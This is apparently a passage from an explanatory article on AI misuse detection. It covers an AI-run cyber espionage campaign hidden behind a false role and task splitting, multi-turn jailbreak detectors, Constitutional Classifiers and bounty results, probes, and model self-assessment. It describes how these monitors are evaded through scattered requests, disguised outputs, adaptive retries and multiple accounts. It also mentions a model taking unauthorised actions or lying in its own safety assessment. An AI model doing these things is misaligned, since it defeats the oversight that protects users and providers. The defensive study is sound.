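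Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. At peak activity, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The company says the false role kept the group unnoticed long enough to launch its campaign, but the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection.

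Anthropic did not disclose which system raised the alarm or whether any single request had been suspicious enough to flag. Its wording suggests that it was monitoring activity over time. The request rate is one plausible signal, but Anthropic cites it only as evidence that the AI was working autonomously, and legitimate agents can also send requests quickly. The company afterwards improved its cyberattack classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

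By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same method had spread to every class of attacker in its cyber investigations. In one espionage operation, a lead agent divided reconnaissance among many sub-agents, and saved files let each session resume where the last had stopped. Splitting also appeared outside hacking. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons spread its software work over many sessions so that none revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. A buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier details, requests that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". These are the cases Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

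In a separate review of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers differed from low-risk ones in how they orchestrated the work, and no longer in technical skill. The company updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous attackers and extended its probes to cover their typical behaviour.

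## Detectors that read the whole conversation

A detector that uses a conversation's history has to fit the messages into its input and combine any evidence they contain. A developer can join all the messages into one text, keep only the latest few, or score each message and keep a running total. More elaborate detectors from 2025 and 2026 use a model trained to connect the messages or to choose the turn when it should step in.

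### One long text or a sliding window

Joining the messages keeps everything but takes a lot of computation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. They relate these tokens to each other through a step called attention, which in its standard form compares every token with every other. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each. Joined, they make 6,144 tokens and require nearly 38 million comparisons in each layer of the model. Processing them separately requires about 1.6 million.

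Long inputs also make detectors less accurate. Chen and colleagues hid harmful passages in encyclopedia text, then repeated the test with real chats as the filler. In the chats, average recall across six guard models fell from 69% at about 250 words to 27% at 32,000. In the encyclopedia test, the models' attention to the harmful passage had dropped by a factor of three to five. Verdicts on harmless text barely changed on average, so a company that tracked only false alarms might not notice the drop in recall. Judging the chats in pieces of 64 to 512 words raised average F1 from 0.47 to 0.71 but required more computation.

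Earlier turns can also mislead a detector that isn't good at using them. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 with and without the conversation history, each time setting the threshold so that the model refused 5% of harmless conversations. In five of six test sets, more attacks succeeded when the model read the history. In one set, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. Qiu and Li, and Pramod and colleagues, had found that history helps, but with detectors they had adapted or instructed to use it.

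A sliding window keeps only the latest messages, which limits the computation for each check but loses the opening of a long conversation. Hu and colleagues tried a window of four messages with Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model, and caught only 36.2% of attacks. The window is probably not the main reason for the low rate, because the same model caught 37.0% when it judged whole conversations under three different instructions and the majority verdict was used.

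### Running scores

A running score takes even less computing, because the system only has to store a few numbers about past messages. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes one for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and have to decide without calling another model. The proxy searches each user message and tool output for telltale phrases in several categories. Each category has a weight, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

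Averaging these scores doesn't work. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the attacker persists, and it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula starts from the highest score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \max_i s_i + 0.45\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.15\,(c-1).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of message $i$, $k$ is the number of messages out of $n$ that matched something, and $c$ is the number of categories matched. The full version also adds points for steadily rising scores and for near-identical retries. Four messages that each score 0.5 in a single category now total 0.95, so the proxy blocks the conversation. One match of 0.3 among four messages totals only 0.41.

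In Corll's test, the proxy caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). But the test favours the detector, because Corll built nearly all of the attacks from sentences that fit its categories. The proxy caught nothing in two other collections whose attacks use innocuous language, one of which contains gradual escalation of the Crescendo type. It adds up the scores of individual messages, so it can't detect an attack if each message scores zero.

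Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a more sensitive score for each turn and add the scores up with the cumulative sum, a statistical method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a series of measurements:

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa).$$

$\Lambda_t$ is the risk of turn $t$ in log-odds, and $\kappa$ is its average in harmless conversations. Suppose that average is −3, a risk of about 5%, and the turns of an attack average −2, or about 12%. No single turn looks alarming, but each adds 1 to the total on average, so a threshold of 4 raises the alarm around the fourth turn. In a harmless conversation, turns above and below the average mostly cancel out.

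SafeDream computes risk from the internal states of the model Qwen2.5-7B and adds it up across turns. If the total comes close to the alarm threshold, a small network simulates attack-like and harmless continuations three turns ahead, and the system raises the alarm early if the two differ enough. On three benchmarks, the alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first gave a harmful answer, with false-positive rates of 6.6–8.0%. Five guardrail methods that judged each turn separately raised the alarm too late on average and had false-positive rates of 11.5–23.8%.

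A system can also learn how to update its running assessment. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which revises an internal state after every turn. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for Prompt-Guard-2, and added less than 20 milliseconds of delay.

### Attention across messages

Hu and colleagues, at the security company Zscaler, split the work into two levels to avoid processing the conversation as one long text. An encoder first processes each message separately, with a marker for user or assistant. It produces a list of numbers that summarizes the message and a similar list for each token. A smaller module then compares the summaries, which can reveal escalation or a return to a request that the model refused earlier. The module also has access to the individual tokens of every message, in case a single phrase matters. It outputs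 the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. Some of the harmless ones resemble attacks in structure, for example because the questions get steadily more complex. The test set had 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them attacks. The researchers also tested versions of the detector with parts removed to find out which parts matter.

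| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Without access to individual tokens | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Without comparison of message summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Simple average of message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

Most of the gain in recall comes from comparing messages with each other, and access to the tokens nearly halves the false alarms. The simple average still catches three quarters of the attacks, so many of them must contain messages that look suspicious on their own.

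Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.9394 for the full detector, 0.07 higher than for Claude Opus 4.7, which has since been superseded. The lead is probably larger, because the precision and recall they give for Opus work out to an F1 of 0.84, not the 0.87 in their table. But the comparison favours the trained detector, because its training data came partly from the same chat collections as the test data and included the same kinds of synthetic attack, though the researchers removed overlapping conversations.

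The design would also need changes before it could protect an agent. The test conversations contain only user and assistant messages, and the detector keeps only the latest 24 messages and cuts each to 256 tokens. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn would soon exceed both limits.

### Stopping at the right turn

Yan and colleagues treat an earlier alarm as better, as long as false alarms stay low. Shen and colleagues argue that an alarm can come too early even in a real attack, because stopping a conversation before it contains enough to be dangerous prevents little harm and may turn away an honest user. Their detector, TurnGate, is therefore designed to flag the first turn at which the model's answer would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful goal.

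At turn $t$, TurnGate receives $x_t$, which consists of the conversation so far, the new question and the answer that the model has written but the user has not yet received. For a harmful goal $g$, $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ equals 1 if this material would be sufficient for a capable person to achieve the goal. The target turn is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\},$$

or infinity if the conversation never gets that far. If TurnGate blocks an answer, the user gets a refusal and the conversation ends.

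To obtain labels, the researchers had an automated attacker pursue known harmful goals. At each turn it tried several questions, continued from promising answers and backed up after refusals. After every answer, an evaluator checked whether the attacker had enough information to carry out the goal, and the label was the first turn at which it did. The researchers also generated harmless conversations that use the same technical vocabulary. They collected 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, all about chemistry or cybersecurity. The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the evaluator judged what a capable person could do with the information.

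TurnGate is based on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Shen and colleagues first trained it to copy the labels. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at the target turn and penalise it for early blocks, missed attacks and false alarms.

| Detector | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks stopped early | Attacks stopped at target turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
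| GPT-5.2, full dialogue with answers | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on turn labels | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

The model trained on whole-conversation labels missed the fewest attacks, but it stopped most of them too early and blocked 39% of the harmless conversations. These labels mark even the innocent opening of an attack as harmful, so the model learns to treat innocent openings as signs of an attack.

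Reinforcement learning halved the share of missed attacks without blocking many more harmless conversations. About two thirds of that gain came from attacks that TurnGate stopped too early, so the training increased TurnGate's caution more than it improved its timing. TurnGate still blocked one in six harmless conversations. The harmless test conversations were deliberately difficult, and ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, but a chemistry teacher or security engineer might well have similar conversations.

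The version of GPT-5.2 that read only user messages uses the Sequential Monitor, a lightweight method that Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed in 2025. It asks a language model to judge all the user's messages so far, without the answers. It caught far more attacks than GPT-5.2 did with the full dialogue, but it also raised twice as many false alarms. Access to the answers therefore isn't enough if the detector hasn't been trained to use them. The comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained without the answers, so it is hard to tell how much they helped TurnGate.

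TurnGate's advantage shrinks against an attacker who responds to its blocks. After five rounds of up to five probing attempts each, the attacker's success rate was nearly 68% against TurnGate and about 77% against Intention Analysis, a method that asks a model to infer the user's intent.

TurnGate also makes more errors on subjects it wasn't trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50% of attacks, compared with 21% when they trained it on cybersecurity. When they trained it only on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, misses rose from 12% to 41%, and it blocked 26% of harmless conversations, up from 3%. A company would have to collect labelled attacks from each field it wants to protect or accept many more errors.

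### Warning the model instead of blocking

A detector can warn the main model instead of ending the conversation. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes STREAM, a small model that reads the conversation and, if it finds signs of malicious intent, adds a warning to the user's latest message. The main model then decides whether to answer.

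STREAM's training data consist of 2,177 conversations. Human raters, who knew the attacker's goal from the start, labelled each turn for attack intent, type of harm and severity. A larger model then wrote the reasoning behind each label for STREAM to learn from.

With GPT-4.1 as the main model, Crescendo's success rate fell from 88% to 18%. The rate for ActorAttack, which hides the goal behind questions about a person or other "actor", fell from 62% to 14%, but the rate for X-Teaming fell only from 100% to 90%. Without training on the labelled conversations, the same small model barely reduced any of the three rates. With o4-mini as the main model, the reductions were smaller, and Crescendo still succeeded 48% of the time.

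The warnings also lowered GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 91.3% to 87.2%, probably because STREAM attached warnings to some harmless questions. A false warning does less damage than a false block because the model can ignore it, but the exam results suggest that it doesn't always.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Developers usually choose a detector's threshold by trying several values on sample data. Conf-Guard instead sets it so that the detector will stop a given share of attacks in time. It uses conformal calibration, which computes a threshold from known examples with a statistical guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

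Conf-Guard gives a conversation a low score when it looks dangerous, and halts it as soon as the score is at or below the threshold. Suppose a developer has 199 recorded attacks, each labelled with the turn at which the model first gives a harmful answer. The developer wants to stop 95% of new attacks before the user receives such an answer.

For each recorded attack, the developer finds the lowest score up to and including the labelled turn. The system would have stopped the attack in time if the threshold was at least as high as that score. The number of attacks it has to stop is

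$$0.95 \times (199 + 1) = 190,$$

so the developer sorts the 199 lowest scores and sets the threshold at the 190th smallest. A new attack of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The chance that the system stops it in time is therefore at least 190 in 200, or 95%. This is an average over possible sets of recorded attacks, so the rate for one particular set may be somewhat higher or lower.

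The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that halted every conversation immediately would satisfy it. Calibrating on harmless conversations instead would limit false alarms but not missed attacks. Conf-Guard is therefore useful only if the score separates attacks from harmless conversations well. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem improved the score by combining a guard model's verdict with a measure of how much a message differs from known harmless ones.

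They then compared detectors at thresholds that refused 5% of harmless conversations. With the best version of Conf-Guard, automated attacks succeeded in 3.4–12.5% of cases. Attacks based on human testers' prompts succeeded in 19.8% of cases against an ordinary model and 47.2% against one instructed to comply. To stop 95% of the attacks based on human prompts, a developer would have to refuse many more harmless conversations.

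The guarantee also assumes that the recorded attacks and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. This assumption allows turns within a conversation to depend on each other, and attackers to change tactics halfway through, as long as the attackers in the recordings behaved in the same way. It fails if attackers learn how the detector works and change their methods after calibration.

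Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem tested a mild version of this problem by calibrating Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and testing it on three others. The guarantee held in most cases but not all. The three were existing strategies not designed to defeat Conf-Guard, so an adaptive attacker could do more damage. Repeated attempts are also a problem, because the guarantee covers only one conversation at a time.

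### Length as a misleading clue

A detector trained on whole conversations may learn to rely on their length, which can depend on how researchers collected the data. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) found an extreme case in *PSYCHOPASS*. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models and represented each conversation as a path of points, one for each message, positioned according to the message's content. They then trained simple classifiers to predict from the path's shape whether the attack had succeeded.

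The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.99, but almost entirely because the conversations differed in length. The program ended an attack as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, whereas failed attacks continued to the limit of eight turns. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because longer conversations also have longer paths.

Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, which is better than chance but too weak to justify blocking anyone. The first two turns alone gave 0.61, so some of the signal appears early. Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance on the first four turns.

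Even this smaller signal comes from an unusual group, because only about 640 of some 5,200 successful attacks lasted six turns. It also only separates successful attacks from failed ones. A company could use it to decide which suspected attacks to examine first, but would need another detector to tell attacks from ordinary conversations.

Length could affect other detectors too. Hu and colleagues found that their detector gave more weight to late messages in attacks than in harmless conversations, and they interpret this as a sign that it recognises escalation. Longer attacks could also explain the difference. To control for length, they added 278 long harmless conversations to the test, but these are only 3% of the harmless cases, while two collections of long attacks supply nearly a fifth of the attacks. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equalising the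 length of attacks and harmless conversations, which would help to separate the two explanations.

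## Classifiers that providers run on live traffic

Hu and colleagues' detector flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations in its test. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would stop 28,000 of them. The provider also has to pay to check every conversation. Anthropic has published the costs, refusal rates and known failures of several classifiers for live traffic. The best documented ones are built to detect jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they aren't meant to catch an injected instruction to pay a false invoice.

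### Separate checks on the request and the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of these classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and restricted content, and it is separate from the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. A language model uses these rules to write harmless and harmful requests and answers. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples or put them into known jailbreak styles, and an automated attacker adds new ones. Anthropic then trains classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

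The system has two classifiers. The input classifier checks the request before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer after every token, without receiving the request. Each check produces a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the classifier stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Because these checks run during generation, users can read the answer while the model is still writing it.

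The classifiers target universal jailbreaks, strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need correct help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. If a jailbreak had an independent 60% chance of producing a detailed answer for each step, it would cover all ten steps of a process only 0.6% of the time. A real attacker could retry the failed steps, so the chance would be higher.

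The main results come from two different systems. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of them, a prototype, for up to $15,000 per report, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and nobody found a strategy that got answers to all ten test questions at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result is little evidence of how well a usable system would resist attacks.

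The second system used smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using a sample of attacks from the bounty programme. About 14% of the attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added as well. The output classifier thus stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

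### Judging the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. The first is reconstruction attacks, which the input classifier may miss because the harmful request reaches it in scattered pieces. The second is output obfuscation, in which the model disguises its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has the request can understand it.

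Such attacks also tend to make the model less capable, so attackers get many wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score about 25%. The difference between the two attacks still worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

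Their remedy is an exchange classifier. It first judges the request alone, as an input classifier does. While the model writes its answer, the classifier then keeps computing a score

$$s_t = h(x, y_{1:t}),$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to and including the latest request and $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer. The older classifiers received either $x$ or $y_{1:t}$ but never both. An answer in code words may look innocent by itself and suspicious next to the request that set up the code. Scattered requests also become easier to recognise once the model starts putting the pieces together.

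Anthropic built the exchange classifier by running its usual input classifier on requests together with partial answers, which required no special training method. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, which had used a smaller model to read the answers.

Anthropic again paid people to attack both designs, this time with eight questions. It counted a strategy as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. Attackers made 13 such findings against the old design in 695,000 queries and two against the exchange classifier in 226,000, about half the rate. Four of the 13 strategies got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one strategy got answers to all eight against the exchange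 classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

With so few findings, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have 3.7 of the 15 findings on average, given its share of the queries, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The 100-hour figure is based on a single finding. The classifiers also guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because earlier tests found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

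The design of an exchange classifier is a stronger reason to expect an improvement than these counts are. The classifier has information that the old classifiers lacked, and the two known attacks exploited that gap. But it still can't connect parts of a task that a user requests in separate conversations.

### A cheap screen and a costlier second opinion

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager instead of declining it.

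A flag from the small classifier doesn't block anything, so that classifier can raise many false alarms. If it flags 10% of harmless traffic and the larger classifier flags 1% of that, the system blocks only 0.1% of harmless traffic. But an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the larger one. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

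The small first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger second-stage one, which received roughly 10% of traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second adds an average of $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ units, so the first stage accounts for $1/1.3$, or 77%, of the total. Any further savings had to come mostly from reducing the compute used by the first stage.

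The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated second-stage classifier alone used three times less compute. Arranging the classifiers in a cascade reduced compute by less than a further factor of two.

Paid attackers made five high-risk findings against the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these strategies got detailed answers to every question. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't prove that none exists, because the result depends on who took part and what tools they had.

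Other safety layers use the same structure. Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade at OpenAI whose first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. Anthropic also uses two stages to check actions proposed by its coding agent, Claude Code.

### Reading the model's internal states

While a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations at each layer. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes these activations as input. Because the model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from the paper, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

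If $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results with a constant $b$:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score $z_t$ into a probability $p_t$ that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of −3 means about 5%.

A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless answer. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over the last $M$ tokens:

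$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

The average covers $M = 16$ tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −3, the average is about −2.3, which corresponds to a 9% probability of harm. Without smoothing, the token that scores 8 would by itself give a probability above 99.9%. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

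Training a probe to judge each token raises a problem that Shen and colleagues also found with whole conversations. The label says only whether the complete exchange is harmful. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% throughout that beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving the error at each token a weight

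$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. With $\tau = 1$, the value in the paper, a token with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the innocent opening a low score without much penalty, as long as its score rises later. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm anywhere is costly, as it would be in practice, because it would cut off the rest of the answer.

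The researchers tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. The best probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and nearly as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse.

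Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and classifier agreed less in their scores than the two classifiers did, which suggests that they pick up partly different signs of harm. The researchers chose the best mix of probe and classifier scores on the same data they used for the test, which usually makes results look better than they are. But an equal mix did nearly as well, so this probably made little difference.

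### The system on live traffic

The final system uses a probe as the first stage of the cascade. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, for example, the combined score is −0.7. The classifier can thus cancel a false alarm from the probe, but the probe's score still affects the result.

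Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it classified real traffic but took no action on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They made one high-risk finding, after 30 hours, and found no universal jailbreak.

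| System | High-risk findings | Attack queries | Cost relative to old design | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute, with the final system using about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the old design. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the drop in refusals is smaller than that contrast suggests. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

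The evidence on robustness is somewhat stronger when the three systems that use exchange classifiers are combined. Together they had eight high-risk findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a gap that large in their favour would occur less than 5% of the time. However, the calculation treats all queries as equally serious attempts, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between the earlier and later programmes.

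Even a good classifier can fail because of the software around it. In the 2025 programme, one apparent universal jailbreak was actually a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that measuring the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed.

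### Who gets the false alarms

A refusal rate of 0.05% means one refusal in 2,000 queries, and some of those refusals are correct. Most users would barely notice the false alarms, which probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles the forbidden subjects. If one query in 200 were about laboratory chemistry or biology, and all the refusals fell on those queries, the system would refuse 10% of them.

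Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. In a later study, a probe had more trouble with harmless science than separate classifiers did. Providers could report refusal rates by field as well as overall, which would give a chemist much more information than the average does.

After Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a new classifier, users complained that it blocked harmless work. Such complaints can help a provider find the kinds of work that a classifier handles badly, but they can't establish a false-positive rate, because people whose requests go through have nothing to report.

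### Asking the model to review its own conversation

A separate classifier has to read the conversation from the beginning, which takes a lot of compute when an agent has worked for hours. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less compute, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

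The method takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory, in the key-value cache. The model only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the extra computation is under 2%. It also reports that users don't see the assessment and that the system leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.

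According to the same account, Claude learned the task from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Anthropic trained Claude to reproduce the assessments but not the conversations before them, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate harmful content. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for using the right format, identifying violations and their categories correctly, and assigning priority scores close to Mythos Preview's.

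At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier. The true recall may be lower, because the figures leave out any misuse that the classifier missed.

凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, again at 1% false positives. Claude could also recognise kinds of misuse absent from its training examples. When the researchers removed all examples of financial fraud, it still caught at least 80% of fraud cases. Providers can't list every kind of misuse in advance, so this ability may be more useful than a slightly higher score on familiar kinds.

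A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 involved misuse, then among 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The priority scores help reviewers decide which flagged conversations to read first.

Blocking would also show attackers when the system has flagged them. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could keep changing their requests until one got through. Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night, and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to the safety team. This has uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer,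 and a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, sets out the main objection to self-assessment. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the prompt that persuaded the main model hasn't influenced it. If an attacker has persuaded Claude that a request is legitimate, Claude may repeat that mistake when it reviews the conversation. An injected instruction could have the same effect, since it is still in the context when the assessment begins.

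The shared context helps with requests that are hard to decode. Ball and colleagues' first proof relied on a filter with less computing time than the model it protects, but a model that has already worked out a hidden request doesn't have to do so again to assess it. The new instruction may also help, because a model that went along with a story may still recognise, when asked directly, that the story contained a dangerous request. The misuse that only self-assessment caught suggests that this often works, but those cases don't show how many others it missed.

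Self-assessment is harder to trust when the model itself is the problem. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment has recorded cases in which Claude took actions the user hadn't authorised, but a model that deliberately deceived its users could also lie in its assessment. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't change by arguing. That seems sensible, and a separate classifier belongs in the combination too, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the main model. Probes fall between self-assessment and a separate classifier, because they use the main model's activations but the model doesn't write the result.

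### Misuse spread over sessions and accounts

The nightly grouping addresses a weakness of every classifier that judges one conversation at a time. An attacker can split a harmful task into parts and send each part as an independent query. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) studies these decomposition attacks. To measure how much they help an attacker, the researchers collected questions that leading models refuse and weaker open models can't answer. If an attacker who uses a weak model together with a leading one gets the right answer, the leading model must have supplied useful parts of it.

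Brown and colleagues found that splitting tasks in this way was effective, and they propose stateful defences, which keep information about a user's earlier queries and use it to judge later ones. These defences can look for parts that fit together or count weak warning signs.

Simply counting the flags on each account can turn a mediocre detector into a fairly good one. Suppose a detector flags 1% of an honest user's conversations and 20% of an attacker's, with each flag independent of the others, and the provider reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. It would review about 0.1% of honest accounts and 79% of attackers' accounts. Real false alarms aren't independent, though, since a toxicologist, for example, may ask similar questions every day and get flagged repeatedly.

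The attacker can also open 20 accounts and hold one conversation on each, so that no account reaches three flags. To catch this attacker, the provider has to link the accounts, for instance through shared payment details or similar patterns of use, but Sun and colleagues' work on unlinkable identities suggests that this may fail. A provider that links accounts too readily could also punish unrelated users who share a network.

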